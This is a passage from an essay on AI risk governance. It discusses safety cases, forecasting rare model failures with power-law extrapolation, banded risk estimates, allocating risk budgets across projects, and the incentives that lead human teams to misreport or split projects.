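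Touzet and colleagues compared nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations, and found that all five combine probability estimates with firm requirements, such as the FAA's ban on designs in which a single failure causes a catastrophe. AI developers find it hard to give comparable guarantees because nobody designs the inner workings of a model piece by piece. A safety case for AI therefore has to rely more on estimates than one for an airliner, even though the estimates for AI are worse. Touzet and colleagues favour research into provably safe AI systems. They suggest that, in the meantime, developers build risk models, independent experts audit them, and regulators compare the results with a tolerance set in advance.

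Ziosi and colleagues raise a more basic doubt, that engineers developed safety cases for mature technology and the cases are less useful when risks are numerous, poorly defined or hard to model. A convincing document can then create a false sense of safety, especially about dangers that nobody has thought of. This objection is strongest for a company-wide case, which covers the most risks. It is also a reason to publish the case's assumptions, so that outsiders can look for what is missing.

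### Forecasting failures as use grows

Jones and colleagues forecast rare behaviours from small tests, which offers a way to keep a safety case up to date as traffic grows. For each test query, they estimate an *elicitation probability*, the chance that the model responds with the unwanted behaviour. This can reveal that a query has a one-in-10,000 chance of causing a failure, even if the model answered it safely during the test.

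They then look only at the riskiest queries. The logarithm of the highest elicitation probability follows a power law, so its magnitude shrinks by about the same proportion with each tenfold increase in queries. In one setup, they measure how the probability grows between the riskiest 1% and the riskiest 0.1% of 1,000 queries, and use this to predict the probability for the riskiest 0.001%, which would appear in a deployment of 100,000 queries.

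Invented figures show how the calculation works:

| Riskiest share of queries | Chance of failure | Power of ten | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 in 1,000,000 | −6 | test |
| 0.1% | 1 in 10,000 | −4 | test |
| 0.01% | about 1 in 460 | −2.67 | forecast |
| 0.001% | about 1 in 60 | −1.78 | forecast |

The exponent shrinks by a third at each step. The company would almost certainly see no failure in its test of 1,000 queries, but it should expect the riskiest of 100,000 real queries to cause a failure about one time in 60.

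A company could use such forecasts to decide when to review a project again. If a project was forecast to use up its share of the budget at 5 million queries a month, the company could schedule a review at 2 million. But the forecasts work only if future queries resemble the test queries. New customers may use a product differently, and attackers search for the worst queries. The forecasts can also be off by more than a factor of ten, so a project that seemed to be using a third of its share could be using over three times its share.

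### Harms that don't fit one scale

Ziosi and colleagues list the lack of a common unit for different harms as one obstacle to combining AI risks. Separate ceilings for each kind of harm avoid part of this problem, because a company can add up harms of one kind even if it can't compare them with others. For example, it could limit the total number of job applicants its hiring tools wrongly reject without deciding how many wrongful rejections are as bad as a death.

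Leaving the harms that are hardest to measure out of a budget would be risky. Raman, Madkour and colleagues argue in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that the most probable hidden danger is the cumulative effect of many AI systems in critical areas, including large-scale discrimination and economic losses from automation. If they are right, a budget that covers only major disasters would omit the harms whose combined effect matters most.

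Separate ceilings for different harms don't settle how to choose between projects. A company that has room for only one more product may have to choose between one that risks deaths and one that risks discrimination. A company without a risk budget also makes such choices, but it doesn't have to write down how it weighed the two harms.

### Numbers that look too precise

Readers may mistake a figure such as 0.005% for a measurement of the risk. Ziosi and colleagues warn that quantitative scores can hide uncertainty and mislead managers who use them to compare different risks or allocate resources. Wisakanto and colleagues therefore recommend broad bands instead of single figures, with each band covering, for example, a factor of ten. Their method combines the estimates for all assessed risks in a report card.

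Bands can still be added up. Suppose 180 projects each have a yearly chance of failure between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000, and another 20 have a chance between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000. The sum for all 200 is at least

180 × 0.00001 + 20 × 0.0001 = 0.38%

and at most ten times that, or 3.8%. The company is clearly below a ceiling of 5% and clearly above one of 0.1%. For a ceiling of 1%, it doesn't know, and a single estimate of 0.9% would have hidden that. It also learns where better information would help most, because the 20 riskier projects account for more than half of the sum.

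Risk estimates for very rare events may span too wide a range to be useful, and Raman and colleagues acknowledge that estimates for new kinds of catastrophe may not give a clear threshold. They still prefer "good, not perfect" thresholds with a safety margin to waiting for better data. A margin makes sense if exceeding the ceiling would be much worse than delaying a useful product. But if the estimates span a factor of 1,000, a company that requires the highest estimate to fall below the ceiling may have to reject almost every project.

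### Splitting projects and using up slack

Teams can often get around a limit by redefining what it applies to. Ziosi and colleagues note that companies may game the thresholds and definitions that regulators use to classify AI systems. Inside a company, a team could split a project with a 0.3% risk into three projects with a 0.1% risk each, and all three would pass a per-project limit of 0.1%.

An allocated budget removes the advantage of counting one project as three if each project's risk is deducted from the budget, because the three parts still use 0.3% in total. Dividing the budget equally among projects would restore the advantage, since the three parts would get three shares. A company can prevent this by giving the budget to a division or product line and letting its managers divide it, because the managers then gain nothing from the split.

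Budgets can also encourage teams to take risks they would otherwise have avoided. If 200 projects have a combined risk of 0.6% under a 1% ceiling, somebody will want to use the remaining 0.4%. Some established safety standards allow an organization to accept a new risk if it has already achieved an equal or greater reduction elsewhere, so a team that makes its product safer can free up room for another project. A board that would be unhappy with a total risk of 1% should set a lower ceiling.

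Reallocating unused risk budget is more dangerous than it looks because risk estimates can be wrong. If a team has badly underestimated its project's risk, the project seems to offer large benefits for little of the budget, so it is likely to receive the unused portion. A company can limit the damage by cancelling unused budget at the end of each year and by adopting the British nuclear rule that an operator already below its limit must still make reasonable improvements.

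### What a central office doesn't know

The team that builds a medical chatbot knows its patients, data and near misses better than a risk office at headquarters does, but it may have a reason to withhold some of this information. A team gains by understating its risk when it seeks approval and by overstating its needs when it requests a share of the risk budget.

Delegation Risk Framework's *Quantified Risk Budgeting* treats this as an incentive problem and suggests independent testers who can block a release, checks by outsiders, and making teams financially responsible for safety failures. Financial responsibility works poorly for rare failures, because if a project has a one-in-1,000 chance of failing each year, its managers will probably have moved on long before anyone has to pay. Independent testing is more promising, although the site considers verification the weakest part of AI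 safety.

Campos and colleagues would make a named manager responsible for each risk, while a chief risk officer runs the process and challenges the estimates but doesn't own any of the risks. Internal auditors would report separately to a committee of the board. The chatbot's developers could still make the first estimate, and the central office would only have to check that every team had used the same units, period and assumptions. The central office may also know things the teams don't, such as that 40 other projects depend on the chatbot's filter.
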